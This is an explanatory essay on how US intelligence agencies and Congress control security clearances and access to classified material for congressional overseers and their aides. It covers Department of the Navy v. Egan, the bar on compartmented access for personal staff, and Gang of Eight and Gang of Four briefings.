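# When the overseen agency controls who is cleared to oversee it

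## How secret information is shared with overseers, and who decides

Overseers of secret government work can examine only what they are given access to, and often the agency they oversee decides who gets access. In the United States, the main overseers of the military and the intelligence agencies are members of Congress and their aides. Investigators inside the executive branch (the President and the departments and agencies under the President) do some of the same work. All of them depend to some degree on the agencies they check for permission to see documents, attend briefings or learn that a program exists. AI developers have a similar arrangement when they choose which outsiders may look at their confidential projects. The government arrangement is older, and most of its rules on clearances are public.

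### Classification, clearance and access

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the classification system still in force. Its three levels depend on the harm that disclosure could cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The agency that produced the information, known as the originating agency, picks the level.

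A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. Under Obama's order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", a further judgment that they require the particular information for their work. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), but the need-to-know requirement keeps nearly all of them from seeing any given secret.

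Two categories carry extra restrictions. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence about or derived from sensitive sources and methods. Access requires separate approval on top of a clearance, so "TS/SCI" means a Top Secret clearance plus that approval. A special access program applies stricter rules to one project or class of information than its classification level requires. Only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access criteria are too weak. To be "read in" is to be formally admitted to such a program and told what it contains. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who has not been read in may not know the program exists.

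Obama's order lets agencies limit what one of their overseers can see. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, checks whether agencies follow the classification rules. For a special access program, an agency head may limit the office's access to the office's director and one other employee, or in extreme cases to the director alone. If an agency head thinks a category of information is too dangerous to show the office at all, they can ask the President to deny access, and the office cannot see the information until the President decides.

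### Members of Congress and their aides

Members of Congress hold no clearances. The Constitution sets the qualifications for their office, and according to the Congressional Research Service, adding a clearance requirement would take a constitutional amendment. Members have access to classified information because they are elected, but they must still have a need to know. The Information Security Oversight Office wrote, in guidance quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that members "are not inherently authorized to receive all classified information" and that agencies provide what Congress needs for its legislative functions.

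Members of Congress rely heavily on their aides, who do need clearances. L. Britt Snider's 1997 CIA monograph, *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, reports in its chapter *How Intelligence-Sharing Works at Present* that members rarely took the time to read even the daily intelligence digest. Those who knew what was in it had usually heard from an aide. So a member whose aides lack access may not know that a document is worth requesting, even if entitled to request it.

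The rules treat personal-office staff, who work for one senator or representative, differently from committee staff. A committee's chair requests clearances for its staff.

### Five decisions inside "control of clearances"

Controlling clearances for congressional staff involves at least five decisions, and different people or institutions make them, though people often speak of an agency's control over clearances as a single power.

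1. Who is eligible? Executive agencies decide. A member or committee chair writes to the chamber's security office, which forwards the aide's application to an agency, most often the Department of Defense. The agency investigates and then grants or refuses the clearance. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) noted the constitutional tension in this: the branch under oversight determines which of its overseers' aides may see its secrets. An aide who is refused can usually appeal only within the agency, and courts generally stay out.

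2. How many posts may be cleared? Congress decides this for itself. Members and chairs choose which posts need a clearance, and House and Senate rules limit how many cleared aides a member's own office may have, and at what level. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) lists these rules, and no agency would have to consent if the chambers changed the numbers.

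3. Who needs a given item? Both branches claim this one. According to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, congressional rules give the need-to-know judgment to the congressional office, while the executive branch gives it to the originating agency. Obama's order defines need-to-know as "a determination within the executive branch". President Clinton's 1995 order, *Access to Classified Information*, had assigned it to "an authorized holder" of the information, which does not on its face confine it to the executive. The agency usually has the document, though, so a stalemate leaves the aide without it.

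4. In what form? An agency can hand over the documents, a summary of them, or only a spoken briefing, with or without aides in the room and with or without notes. The agency largely chooses the form for material it still holds, and by law the President may confine notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members. Once a committee has the material, the committee sets terms for everyone else. The House intelligence committee can give a member from outside the committee full access, partial access or a briefing, and can rule on notes and cleared aides. Even then, the Congressional Research Service reports, its rules allow limits at the executive branch's request.

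5. When does access end? Here several people can act alone. An agency can revoke the clearance. The member or chair can dismiss the aide, and either chamber's penalties for a security breach include loss of clearance. In the House, as POGO describes, reassignment also switches a clearance off until someone determines that the new job requires it.

Agencies share much of their intelligence with Congress according to custom, and Snider found no written rules on this sharing that both branches had agreed to. In 1977, for instance, the CIA and the House intelligence committee reached an informal understanding that especially sensitive intelligence would go only to the chairman, the chief counsel and two staff directors. Such an understanding determines who on a committee has a need to know, without changing anyone's clearance.

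### Department of the Navy v. Egan

The executive branch's legal claim to these decisions rests largely on a Supreme Court case about Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, older convictions he had left off his job application, and his own account of past drinking problems. Every job at the facility was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Board could examine the merits of the clearance decision.

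In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court held that the civil service statute did not authorize the Merit Systems Protection Board to review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny Egan a security clearance. Justice Blackmun (1988) called the question "narrow". The Board could check only whether the Navy had really denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether a transfer was feasible, and whether Egan had received the procedures due to him.

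Blackmun's reasons went well beyond the statute. He wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes mainly from the role of Commander in Chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant." He also argued that a clearance is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and that the reason for doubt may be no fault of theirs, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. In his view, an outside body without expertise cannot judge how much of that risk is acceptable. Quoting an earlier case, he agreed that an agency head who is responsible for the secrets "should have the final say" on whom to trust with them.

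Blackmun also made a statutory argument. An agency should grant a clearance only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, a test that favors refusal. The Board asks whether the preponderance of the evidence supports the agency, which would favor granting the clearance. Blackmun thought it extremely unlikely that Congress had wanted the Board to second-guess clearances on that basis. White, one of three dissenters in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, replied that the existing statutes already protected secrets while giving an employee a hearing on the underlying reasons.

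Blackmun wrote in the majority opinion that courts have been reluctant to intrude on the executive in national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and that sentence has mattered a great deal since.

Whether any of this governs Congress's own staff is disputed. The constitutional passage in *Egan* is about deciding who can be trusted to "occupy a position in the Executive Branch", which a senator's aide does not do. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a memorandum for the Law Library of Congress, argued that the case was fundamentally about interpreting a statute and that officials had inflated it into a claim of unchecked presidential power. It concluded that "nothing in Egan recognizes a plenary or exclusive power" over classified information (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). In an earlier case, *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the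 Supreme Court suggested that Congress could write its own classification procedures, subject to executive privilege.

Presidents have read their authority more broadly. In a 1996 opinion, the Department of Justice argued that Congress could not constitutionally give lower-ranking executive employees a right to pass national security information to a member of Congress without authorization. *Who Gets Access*, a 2019 Foreign Policy Research Institute essay sympathetic to executive control, collected similar claims that George W. Bush and Donald Trump made when signing bills that touched on access to secrets. Congress has never accepted this view. In 1994 it ordered the President to establish access procedures binding on the whole executive branch. A few years later, according to a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing, a conference committee adopted language giving the two branches "equal standing"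 in handling national security information.

Fisher's narrow reading of *Egan* is the stronger one, but it is of limited use to an aide without access if no court will apply it. When Snider wrote in 1997, no case had reached the courts in which the executive refused to give Congress intelligence it had requested for its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* describes control over access as largely shared between the branches, and the extent of any independent presidential power as undetermined. Until that question is settled, the executive has the advantage because it holds the documents.

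### The problem, and the case for agency control

The worry about all this can be put as a short argument:

1. An overseer of secret work can examine only what it is admitted to.
2. The overseen agency decides, to a large extent, who is admitted, to what and on what terms.
3. Agencies sometimes have reasons to keep their own conduct from overseers, and those reasons are strongest when the conduct is unlawful, mistaken or embarrassing.
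4. An overseer who is refused usually cannot tell a refusal made for security from one made to avoid scrutiny, because telling them apart would take the information refused.
5. So oversight can fail where it is most needed, even if every official involved follows the rules.

One can accept Premise 3 without having a low opinion of intelligence officers. Obama's order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment, presumably because some officials are tempted to do so. The ban applies to the decision to classify, not to an official's finding that an aide has no need to know about a properly classified program.

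Premise 2 is easier to attack. Congress sets its own caps, writes the agencies' budgets and can legislate. Agencies also share a great deal without resistance. By Snider's count, the CIA gave Congress 188 substantive briefings in 1975 and 420 in 1979, and each intelligence committee received about 5,000 publications in 1995. Most of that material was analysis of foreign events, so it is weak evidence of how freely an agency shows overseers its own operations, where premise 3 applies.

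The argument for leaving control with the agencies starts with the risk of leaks. Each additional reader could disclose a secret, and disclosure can get people killed. According to the CIA monograph, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, caused the death or imprisonment of virtually all of the agency's Soviet agents in the mid-1980s. Ames was an insider, so his case is better evidence of the harm leaks can do than of who leaks. A source deciding whether to risk prison also has to trust the agency's promise of secrecy, which the agency can hardly make if others decide who learns the source's name.

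Executive control also allows uniform standards, since an agency can hold a committee aide to the same criteria as an analyst. If each of the 535 members of Congress vetted their own aides, there could be hundreds of standards, and a foreign intelligence service would need to get past only the laxest. Blackmun argued that the official who must answer for a loss should choose whom to trust, which also favors executive control. Intelligence officials gave Snider a further reason for withholding raw reports, which are unevaluated and usually come from a single source. Readers without the surrounding evidence may mistake a false report for a true one. Some committee aides resented the restriction, since many people in the executive branch received the same reports.

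These arguments are strongest on eligibility, because agencies have the investigators and experience to predict whether an aide will keep a secret. Whether a committee needs a particular document to judge a program is mostly a question about the committee's work, where the agency has less expertise. The agency also has an interest in the answer if the document reflects badly on it. Blackmun wrote that agencies must have broad discretion over "who may have access" to classified information, and executive lawyers can fairly cite that phrase for need-to-know as well, but his argument for it was about predicting how a person will behave.

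## The limits on clearances for congressional staff

The most important limit on congressional aides depends on whom they work for much more than on whether a particular aide can be trusted. From at least 1977 until 2021, aides in the personal offices of ordinary senators and representatives could not hold access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), while aides doing similar work for committees could. The Senate relaxed this rule in 2021, but the House still has it. The intelligence agencies applied the rule first, and both chambers later applied it through their own security manuals.

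### Turner's policy

In the spring of 1977, Senator Alan Cranston of California asked the CIA to give his personal assistant "compartmented" access, meaning access to SCI. Stansfield Turner, who as Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies, responded by asking CIA staff for guidelines covering all congressional aides. According to the CIA's *Proposed Guidelines for Congressional Staff Access to Classified Information* (1977), he planned to present them to Vice President Walter Mondale and, through him, to the leaders of Congress, "who will hopefully agree".

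By November, the acting chairman of Turner's security committee had told the intelligence agencies to approve SCI access for committee staff "as required" but not for personal staff, in a memorandum later released by the CIA (1977). Six days after the memorandum, Turner wrote to Senator Daniel Inouye, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, that members had asked him several times that year to clear their personal aides (*Letter to the Honorable Daniel K. Inouye from Stansfield Turner*, 1977). He said he had followed "our established policy" each time, clearing only permanent staff of committees with a jurisdictional interest. The word "established" suggests that the policy predated the letter, though Turner did not say who first adopted it.

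Some senators had a "staff designee", a personal aide whom the senator assigned to help with one committee's work. Turner also applied the limit to these designees by treating them as personal staff, and he told Inouye that the committees concerned had agreed.

In July 1978 Turner wrote to House Speaker Thomas O'Neill and to Vice President Mondale, who presided over the Senate, that he had "reaffirmed this policy" of refusing compartmented access to personal staff. Frederick Hitz, Turner's legislative counsel, enclosed the letter to O'Neill in *Letter to Honorable George H. Mahon from Frederick P. Hitz* (1978), addressed to the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee. Turner made one exception, for selected aides in the offices of the chambers' leaders. Robert Byrd and Howard Baker, the Senate's majority and minority leaders, had just asked for this access for their own staff, and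 Turner said he would honor the request. He also had his legislative counsel review every request for compartmented access for congressional staff.

Turner's letter to the Speaker reads more like notice than the agreement POGO describes. He announced a policy already in force, told O'Neill who would run it, and said he "would welcome your support" in getting committee chairmen to accept it. Hitz told Mahon that Turner had written "informing" the Speaker of the program, and he used the same word to the chairman of House Armed Services in *Letter to Honorable Melvin Price from Frederick P. Hitz* (1978). POGO cites letters in both directions, so O'Neill may have replied and consented. But three months later Hitz was trying to win over the chairmen, and he would surely have mentioned the Speaker's endorsement if he had it. Most likely, Turner set the rule and the leaders of Congress went along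 with it. They had less reason to object than other members, since the exception gave them cleared aides.

A file from September 1978 shows how the new procedure worked. Investigators for the House Appropriations Committee were studying whether the AWACS, an Air Force radar plane, could survive an attack. Their chief asked the Pentagon to give one of them, David Harbold, special clearances for about six months. The Pentagon recommended approval and passed the request to the CIA. Two weeks after the committee's letter, Hitz (1978) approved the request in *Letter to Brigadier General William W. Maurer from Frederick Hitz*, writing that "a valid need for access has been demonstrated". The Defense Department could then start deciding whether Harbold was eligible. In May of that year, according to a note released by the CIA (1978), the Pentagon was still validating need-to-know for Senate Appropriations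 aides itself.

*Letter to Brigadier General William W. Maurer from Frederick P. Hitz* (1978) records that Hitz approved a second Appropriations aide in October. The CIA was now deciding what a congressional committee needed to know to examine a military aircraft, though the two quick approvals are no evidence that it used its review to obstruct anyone.

### How good were Turner's reasons?

Turner worried mainly about how many people might get access, a number he told Inouye would be "formidable" with 535 members of Congress. In 1978, according to figures in the correspondence that POGO cites, 431 congressional staff had compartmented clearances and another 591 had Secret or Top Secret ones. The 431 included staff at support agencies such as the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Adding one aide with a compartmented clearance for every member would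 have more than doubled the 431.

That would have been a large increase, but it is an argument for a cap rather than a ban. Turner could have allowed one aide per member, or one for each member of certain committees. He accepted a softer limit for the GAO in October 1978, when he agreed in *Letter to Honorable Elmer B. Staats from Stansfield Turner* (Turner, 1978) that its staff could have compartmented access for inquiries that Congress had requested, case by case and for limited periods.

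Turner also said he was asking the executive branch to show the same restraint. He had frozen the number of compartmented clearances there and expected to cut it. POGO notes, however, that the number of executive branch staff with clearances has since grown, and by October 2017 about 1.19 million federal employees and contractors had access to Top Secret information. Clearing a few hundred more congressional aides would hardly change the number of people who could leak.

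Mandy Smithberger, who directed POGO's Center for Defense Information, cited a remark by former CIA Director George Tenet that 95 percent of leaks come from the executive branch (*Testimony of Mandy Smithberger*, 2019). The executive branch also has nearly all of the people with clearances, so the remark is weak evidence of whether a cleared aide is more or less likely to leak than a cleared analyst.

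Turner raised storage as a practical objection, writing that committees had rules and procedures for storing compartmented documents and members' offices did not. But an aide can read a document in a committee's secure room and leave it there. Committees needed approval for their rooms too. In May 1978 a Senate ethics subcommittee investigating leaks asked the agency to accredit its room for compartmented material, in a letter released by the CIA (1978). Agency security staff had already helped design the room's protection. Money and physical security could solve the storage problem, and the Senate later did much to solve it. A provision reproduced by Justia authorizes the Senate's security office to run a central repository for classified material in the Capitol.

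Turner's point about discipline was better, and in 1977 it was probably the strongest reason for the bar. A committee can punish its own staff for breaking its rules, but a personal aide answers to one member, who may not want to punish a leak that helped the member politically. Congress has since closed much of the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House has required every employee since 1995 to swear an oath of secrecy before seeing classified information, and the Senate requires a nondisclosure agreement from all cleared staff. Prosecutors can also charge either kind of aide. Smithberger pointed to the prosecution of James Wolfe, who worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee. His case also suggests that committee discipline is not a complete safeguard.

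Turner's remaining reason was that a committee's chairman "is in the best position to determine a staff member's actual need to know". But eight months later he gave his own legislative counsel the job of validating that need, so the chairman's judgment became a request for the CIA to review. Even if chairs know best what their committees are working on, a member may want to examine something that the chair would rather leave alone. Smithberger made this complaint about the House Intelligence Committee, where she said the staff largely reflect the interests of the chair or the senior minority member.

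Turner also wrote in his 1978 letters that most congressional requests could be met without revealing sources and methods. In his guidelines, he therefore told agencies to offer a version of the intelligence without those details, and to give direct access only if someone showed that this version was inadequate. It would be adequate for many purposes. But the removed details may be essential for judging how far to believe a report, and an aide who has not seen them will struggle to show that they are needed.

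### From CIA policy to congressional rule

Turner's successor, William Casey, reissued the guidelines in May 1986. The CIA's *Revised Guidelines and Procedures for the Issuance of Compartmented Approvals* kept the ban: "Personal staff of Members of Congress shall not be granted compartmented approvals." It also kept the exception for leadership aides and the CIA's power to validate need-to-know.

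Congress then set up its own security offices. In 1987 the Senate created the Office of Senate Security, which takes policy direction from the majority and minority leaders, according to the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 106th Congress*. The office issued its first security manual in 1988. The House set up a similar office through an exchange of letters in 2003. POGO tried to obtain those letters, but the Congressional Research Service no longer had a copy and the House Administration Committee could not find one.

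It is therefore hard to say exactly when the House adopted the bar, or whether anyone there debated it. But the House's rule closely resembles Turner's policy. Under the House manual, committee and leadership staff can have access to SCI, but personal-office staff cannot. Like Turner's policy, the manual counts aides whom a member shares with a committee as personal staff.

In 1978, a member whose aide could not get SCI access had a dispute with the CIA. Today the House's own rule blocks the request, so no agency has to make or defend a refusal. It is therefore misleading to call the present bar an executive restriction, whatever its origin.

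According to the Congressional Research Service, current House rules allow each member two aides with clearances up to Top Secret. The House does not allow interim clearances while an investigation is under way, and it stops processing requests in a retiring member's last year.

Senators also get two cleared aides, but they have more room for additions. A senator may also have one cleared fellow or detailee on loan from the executive branch and one cleared system administrator. Senators on the Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Homeland Security committees, or on two Appropriations subcommittees (Defense, and State and Foreign Operations), may have a third cleared aide. A senator can ask the majority or minority leader to waive the limits.

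### How the Senate loosened the bar

The Senate first got around the bar for its own Intelligence Committee in October 2004, when it voted 79 to 6 for a resolution giving each committee member a "designated representative". Senators can choose someone loyal to them, but the committee hires and employs the representative. This avoids the objection Turner raised in 1977, when he refused designees because he counted them as personal staff. Representatives must meet the committee's clearance requirements, and they have the same access to committee records as other committee staff, "as determined by the Chairman and Vice Chairman", in the text reprinted by POGO.

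The bar still had a large effect outside that committee. In April 2019, 637 Senate staff had active clearances, 284 of them at the TS/SCI level, according to POGO. Only 37 of the 100 senators had an aide who could see SCI. These figures are not comparable with the 431 of 1978, which covered both chambers and the support agencies, and the House published no count. The bar also kept a growing amount of material from the other 63 senators' offices. Issue One, which campaigned for the change, reports in *Senate increases access to sensitive information* that the amount of information classified TS/SCI tripled between 2007 and 2017.

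In September 2019 Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut proposed letting each senator on five national security panels nominate one personal aide for SCI access. He withdrew the amendment the same day. Murphy told Bloomberg Government (*Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*) that Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, was going to oppose it and had not explained why. McConnell's staff did not respond to the outlet's questions. Smithberger suggested that party leaders gain little by sharing access with ordinary members because the leaders' own aides already have what they need. This is a critic's guess about motive, but it fits the history, since Turner's exception had covered leaders from the start.

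Murphy's amendment was also modest in that it let agencies keep their precedence in deciding need-to-know. A Senate aide told Bloomberg Government that the executive branch could also decline to clear the extra staff, but thought this unlikely because agencies usually follow directions from the committees that fund them.

On November 16, 2021, Chuck Schumer, by then majority leader, told Democratic senators at a lunch that every senator could have one personal aide with TS/SCI clearance, on top of the existing allowance. The Hill's *Senators' personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) reported this from Politico's account. The next day, ClearanceJobs' *Senators Seek to Change Security Clearance Rules* (2021) still described the change as one senators were seeking. But *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance*, in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter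 on Congress whose publisher had lobbied for the change, treated it as settled.

The change Schumer announced in 2021 is probably still in force, but no public document from after that year confirms it. The Congressional Research Service updated its account of the Senate rules in May 2026 and did not list the extra aide. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because it drew those rules from a manual dated November 2020, a year before the announcement. The two leaders direct the security office's policy and could have made the change without reissuing the manual.

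### The House proposals

The House has not followed the Senate. Eight members of the House Intelligence Committee wrote a letter about staff access in March 2016, and that September 33 organizations urged the Speaker and the minority leader to strengthen House oversight of intelligence. In November 2021, First Branch Forecast's *Clearances, Compensation, and Censure* reported that the House policy was unchanged. Even members of the House Intelligence Committee lack the designated aides that their Senate counterparts have.

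Smithberger made the fullest case to a House Appropriations subcommittee in April 2019. She asked for one aide with TS/SCI clearance for each member of the Intelligence and Armed Services committees and the Defense appropriations subcommittee, 97 seats in all. A new clearance cost about $5,000, most of it paid by the executive branch, so the proposal would have cost around half a million dollars.

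Two objections came up. One was that designated aides would make the committee more partisan. Saxby Chambliss, a Republican who had been vice chairman of the Senate committee, said he had found otherwise. The chairman and vice chairman there approved every designee, which in his view encouraged collaboration. (The same practice gives those two senators a veto over who assists their colleagues.)

The other objection was that Congress should fight over-classification instead of clearing more staff. Smithberger rightly called this a false choice. Reforming classification would take years and require the agencies' cooperation, while the House can change its own staff rules alone. Some secrets would also remain properly classified after any reform, including those that most need oversight.

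House reformers have also had trouble getting basic figures. In 2019 Representatives Susan Davis and Derek Kilmer proposed an annual public count of congressional staff with clearances. The House Rules Committee did not allow a vote on their amendment, and it gave no reason, according to POGO. Appropriators did ask the House Sergeant at Arms, who handles the chamber's clearances, to report how long processing takes.

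Jack Brooks, a former chairman of the House Government Operations Committee, thought executive control of clearances violated the separation of powers. He set up a parallel process in which the GAO vetted his committee's staff, but the agencies still held the documents.

The most recent House proposal is much narrower. House Resolution 46, introduced in the Congress that began in January 2025, would let certain service members with Defense Department clearances work in the House without counting toward the limit of two. It would not change the bar on SCI.

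### One question, two aides

After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, President Donald Trump said Soleimani had been about to attack American embassies. Murphy and eight other senators asked for a classified briefing on the claim. Suppose the evidence for such a claim is an intercepted conversation, which would be SCI, and two aides want to know whether the conversation supports it. One works in the personal office of a representative on the Armed Services Committee, and the other is the designated aide of a senator on the Intelligence Committee.

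The House aide's search might go like this:

1. The representative uses one of the office's two places and asks the Sergeant at Arms to seek a clearance. An executive agency investigates and grants Top Secret. The aide sees nothing classified in the meantime.
2. The aide reads a Top Secret assessment with the source removed. It states that attacks were "likely", without the words of the intercept or its date.
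3. The aide asks for the intercept. The House rule rules this out, so the agency never has to consider whether the aide needs it.
4. The aide turns to the Armed Services Committee's own staff, some of whom have SCI access. They work for the chair, who may have other priorities, and they cannot tell the aide what the intercept contains.
5. The representative may get to read the intercept or hear a briefing on it, but cannot discuss it with the aide afterward.

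The Senate aide starts from a different position:

1. The senator chooses the aide, the committee hires them, and an executive agency investigates and approves TS/SCI.
2. The aide searches the committee's files, on whatever terms the chairman and vice chairman have set. If the intercept is there, the aide reads it.
3. If it is not there, the committee asks the agency for it. The agency may send it, offer a summary, or deny that the committee needs it.
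4. If the intercept arrives, the aide compares it with the President's words. Perhaps the general spoke of attacks on embassies in general, with no date and no order. The aide can tell the senator exactly that, in a secure room.
5. The senator asks the agency's director which passage shows that an attack was imminent.

The Senate aide can still fail at the third step, and then the senator is not much better off than the representative. But the senator at least knows that a particular agency has refused access to a particular document, and can raise this with the committee or respond through the agency's budget. The representative has been refused only by the House. Jane Harman, a former senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described what a member in that position has to do, in a remark Smithberger quoted: "You have to play 20 questions."

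## Briefings for eight members, without staff or notes

When a covert action is especially sensitive, the law lets the President tell only eight senior members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. By custom, those members have heard the briefing without staff and without taking notes, so they sometimes have to judge secret programs without an aide's help. No statute requires either restriction.

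### What the statute requires

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50, defines a covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence do not count. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The President makes a "finding", a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the written finding may follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or of any statute.
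2. Normally the President reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action begins.
3. The President may instead report it only to the eight, after determining that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The President may add other congressional leaders.
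4. The President must give written reasons for the limit, though the text does not specify who receives them. Each committee's chair gets a signed copy of the finding.
5. The President must tell the other committee members that a finding has gone only to the eight, and must give them a general description of it.
6. Within 180 days the President must either open the finding to all committee members or send the eight a new statement of why the limit is still essential. Another 180 days then begin, and the President may renew the limit any number of times.

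The description in step 5 need only be "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing" the other members. A sentence saying that the finding concerns weapons programs in the Middle East might be enough.

The President can also give no advance notice, but must then "fully inform" both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a Congressional Research Service report, Cumming (2010) interpreted this to mean that a President who skips advance notice cannot tell only the eight members afterward.

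The President alone decides whether the circumstances are extraordinary, and section 3093 gives Congress no way to appeal. Congress also cannot veto a covert action under the statute. Senator Howard Baker had language added in 1980 to make that clear.

### Changes since 1980

The rule began as a way to give Congress more notice. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a military team to rescue American hostages in Iran, and his administration told the intelligence committees only after the attempt had failed. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) reports that Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious. Some of his colleagues sympathized with Carter, and one senior Republican said, "To hell with the Congress." Bayh suggested that future Presidents tell a group of five or seven members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism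 would know". Later that year Congress set the number at eight.

The sponsors expected the eight to decide when the full committees would be told of an action. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said this would happen "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate". The present text instead makes the President responsible for informing the other members, and the President can keep renewing the limit on who is briefed.

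Congress rewrote the provision in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. The House and Senate negotiators said that notice to the eight was meant for actions of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. They also expected the executive branch to tell equally few of its own people, but the statute contains neither condition.

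The negotiators also argued with the White House about what "timely" meant, which the text still doesn't specify. The negotiators said it meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to give notice within a few days but would rely on his constitutional powers if he waited longer.

Most of the present safeguards date from 2010, when Congress required that the reasons be in writing and added the 180-day review, the notice and general description for other committee members, and a record of which members the President told and when. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013), an update of Cumming's report, says that the renewed reasons go to all committee members. But under the U.S. Code they go only to the eight, so the other members need not be told why the limit continues. Amendments since 2010 have not changed who gets notice.

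### The Gang of Four

The Gang of Four consists of the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Agencies brief them, usually orally, on very sensitive activities other than covert actions, mostly intelligence collection programs. If the CIA secretly sabotaged a foreign weapons plant, that would be a covert action, and the President could limit notice to the eight. If it tapped the plant's telephones to find out what the plant made, that would be collection, and by custom the agency might tell only the four.

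No statute provides for this practice, and Rollins and Lange found no mention of it in either committee's rules. It is older than the committees, which date from 1976 and 1977. Its supporters rely on a different section of the law, which requires agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. James Clapper, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, said this qualification gave him some latitude over how, but not whether, to inform the committees.

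Some critics call the practice unlawful because no statute authorizes it. Their case is reasonable, since Congress wrote a conditional exception for covert actions but nothing similar for collection. But the "due regard" clause must allow agencies to withhold something. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that telling the four may in certain cases satisfy the reporting duty.

Whoever is right, the custom has fewer safeguards than the statute. Under the custom, the President need not determine that the circumstances are extraordinary, and nobody has to write down reasons or tell the other committee members that a briefing took place. David Petraeus told senators in 2011, before becoming CIA director, that "any limited notification" had to be reconsidered within 180 days, but the text of section 3093 applies that deadline only to covert actions.

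### The bans on notes and staff

In January 2006 Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained to President George W. Bush about these briefings. She wrote that members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or even discuss what they had heard with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the committee, said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings under Bush. Officials have sometimes briefed the eight by secure telephone, and often one at a time, according to Cumming.

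Section 3093 does not mention notes, lawyers or aides. Rollins and Lange concluded that "arguably" no statutory provision restricts whether committee leaders share what they learn with their committees, and that apparently none governs access for cleared committee staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, describing an earlier edition of the same report, called the ban on sharing "more a matter of convention than a binding requirement". That is a little firmer than the Service's own wording, but the statute's silence supports it. Sharing also has precedent, as Bayh recalled that he and his vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, kept some restricted information to themselves and decided to tell the whole committee about other matters.

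Members comply partly because Congress never set terms of its own. The 1980 law required the President and the committees each to establish procedures, but Erwin found nothing in the committees' rules about how the eight should handle a notification. Members who took part said the executive branch had insisted on the procedures that did exist. Reyes said that the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

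Members also depend on the administration for the next briefing. If a leader insists on bringing a lawyer, the official may decline to talk, and the statute lets the President give no advance notice. Telling a colleague is personally risky because the ethics committees of both chambers can investigate unauthorized disclosures of intelligence. A member who had misjudged the law would find out during the investigation. And some members agree that fewer people should know.

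The main reason is probably that members depend on getting the next briefing, since this would affect even a member who was sure that the restrictions had no legal force. But the evidence is a handful of recollections, mostly from one administration. Cumming could not establish whether the eight had ever asked to be briefed together.

### Are restricted briefings worth having?

Supporters start with the risk of leaks, which could be deadly during a hostage rescue. This is a good argument for a short list while an operation is under way, but a much weaker one for keeping the list short years later or for denying each of the eight members a cleared lawyer. Eight lawyers would add little risk to an operation that hundreds of officials and contractors already knew about.

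A better argument is that limited notice may be the only early notice Congress can get. That was true in 1980, when Carter told the committees nothing beforehand. The argument also persuaded some members who had complained about the briefings. In 2009 Senators John Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe wrote that the procedure could serve an important purpose for "quick and timely notifications" of extraordinarily sensitive actions. But early notice is useful only if the members who receive it can evaluate the plan and respond to it.

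Supporters reply that the eight can complain to the President directly and that Congress controls the money. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House committee, said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything'", he told The Hill in 2009. His example shows that a private objection can work, at least when it comes from a member of the President's own party.

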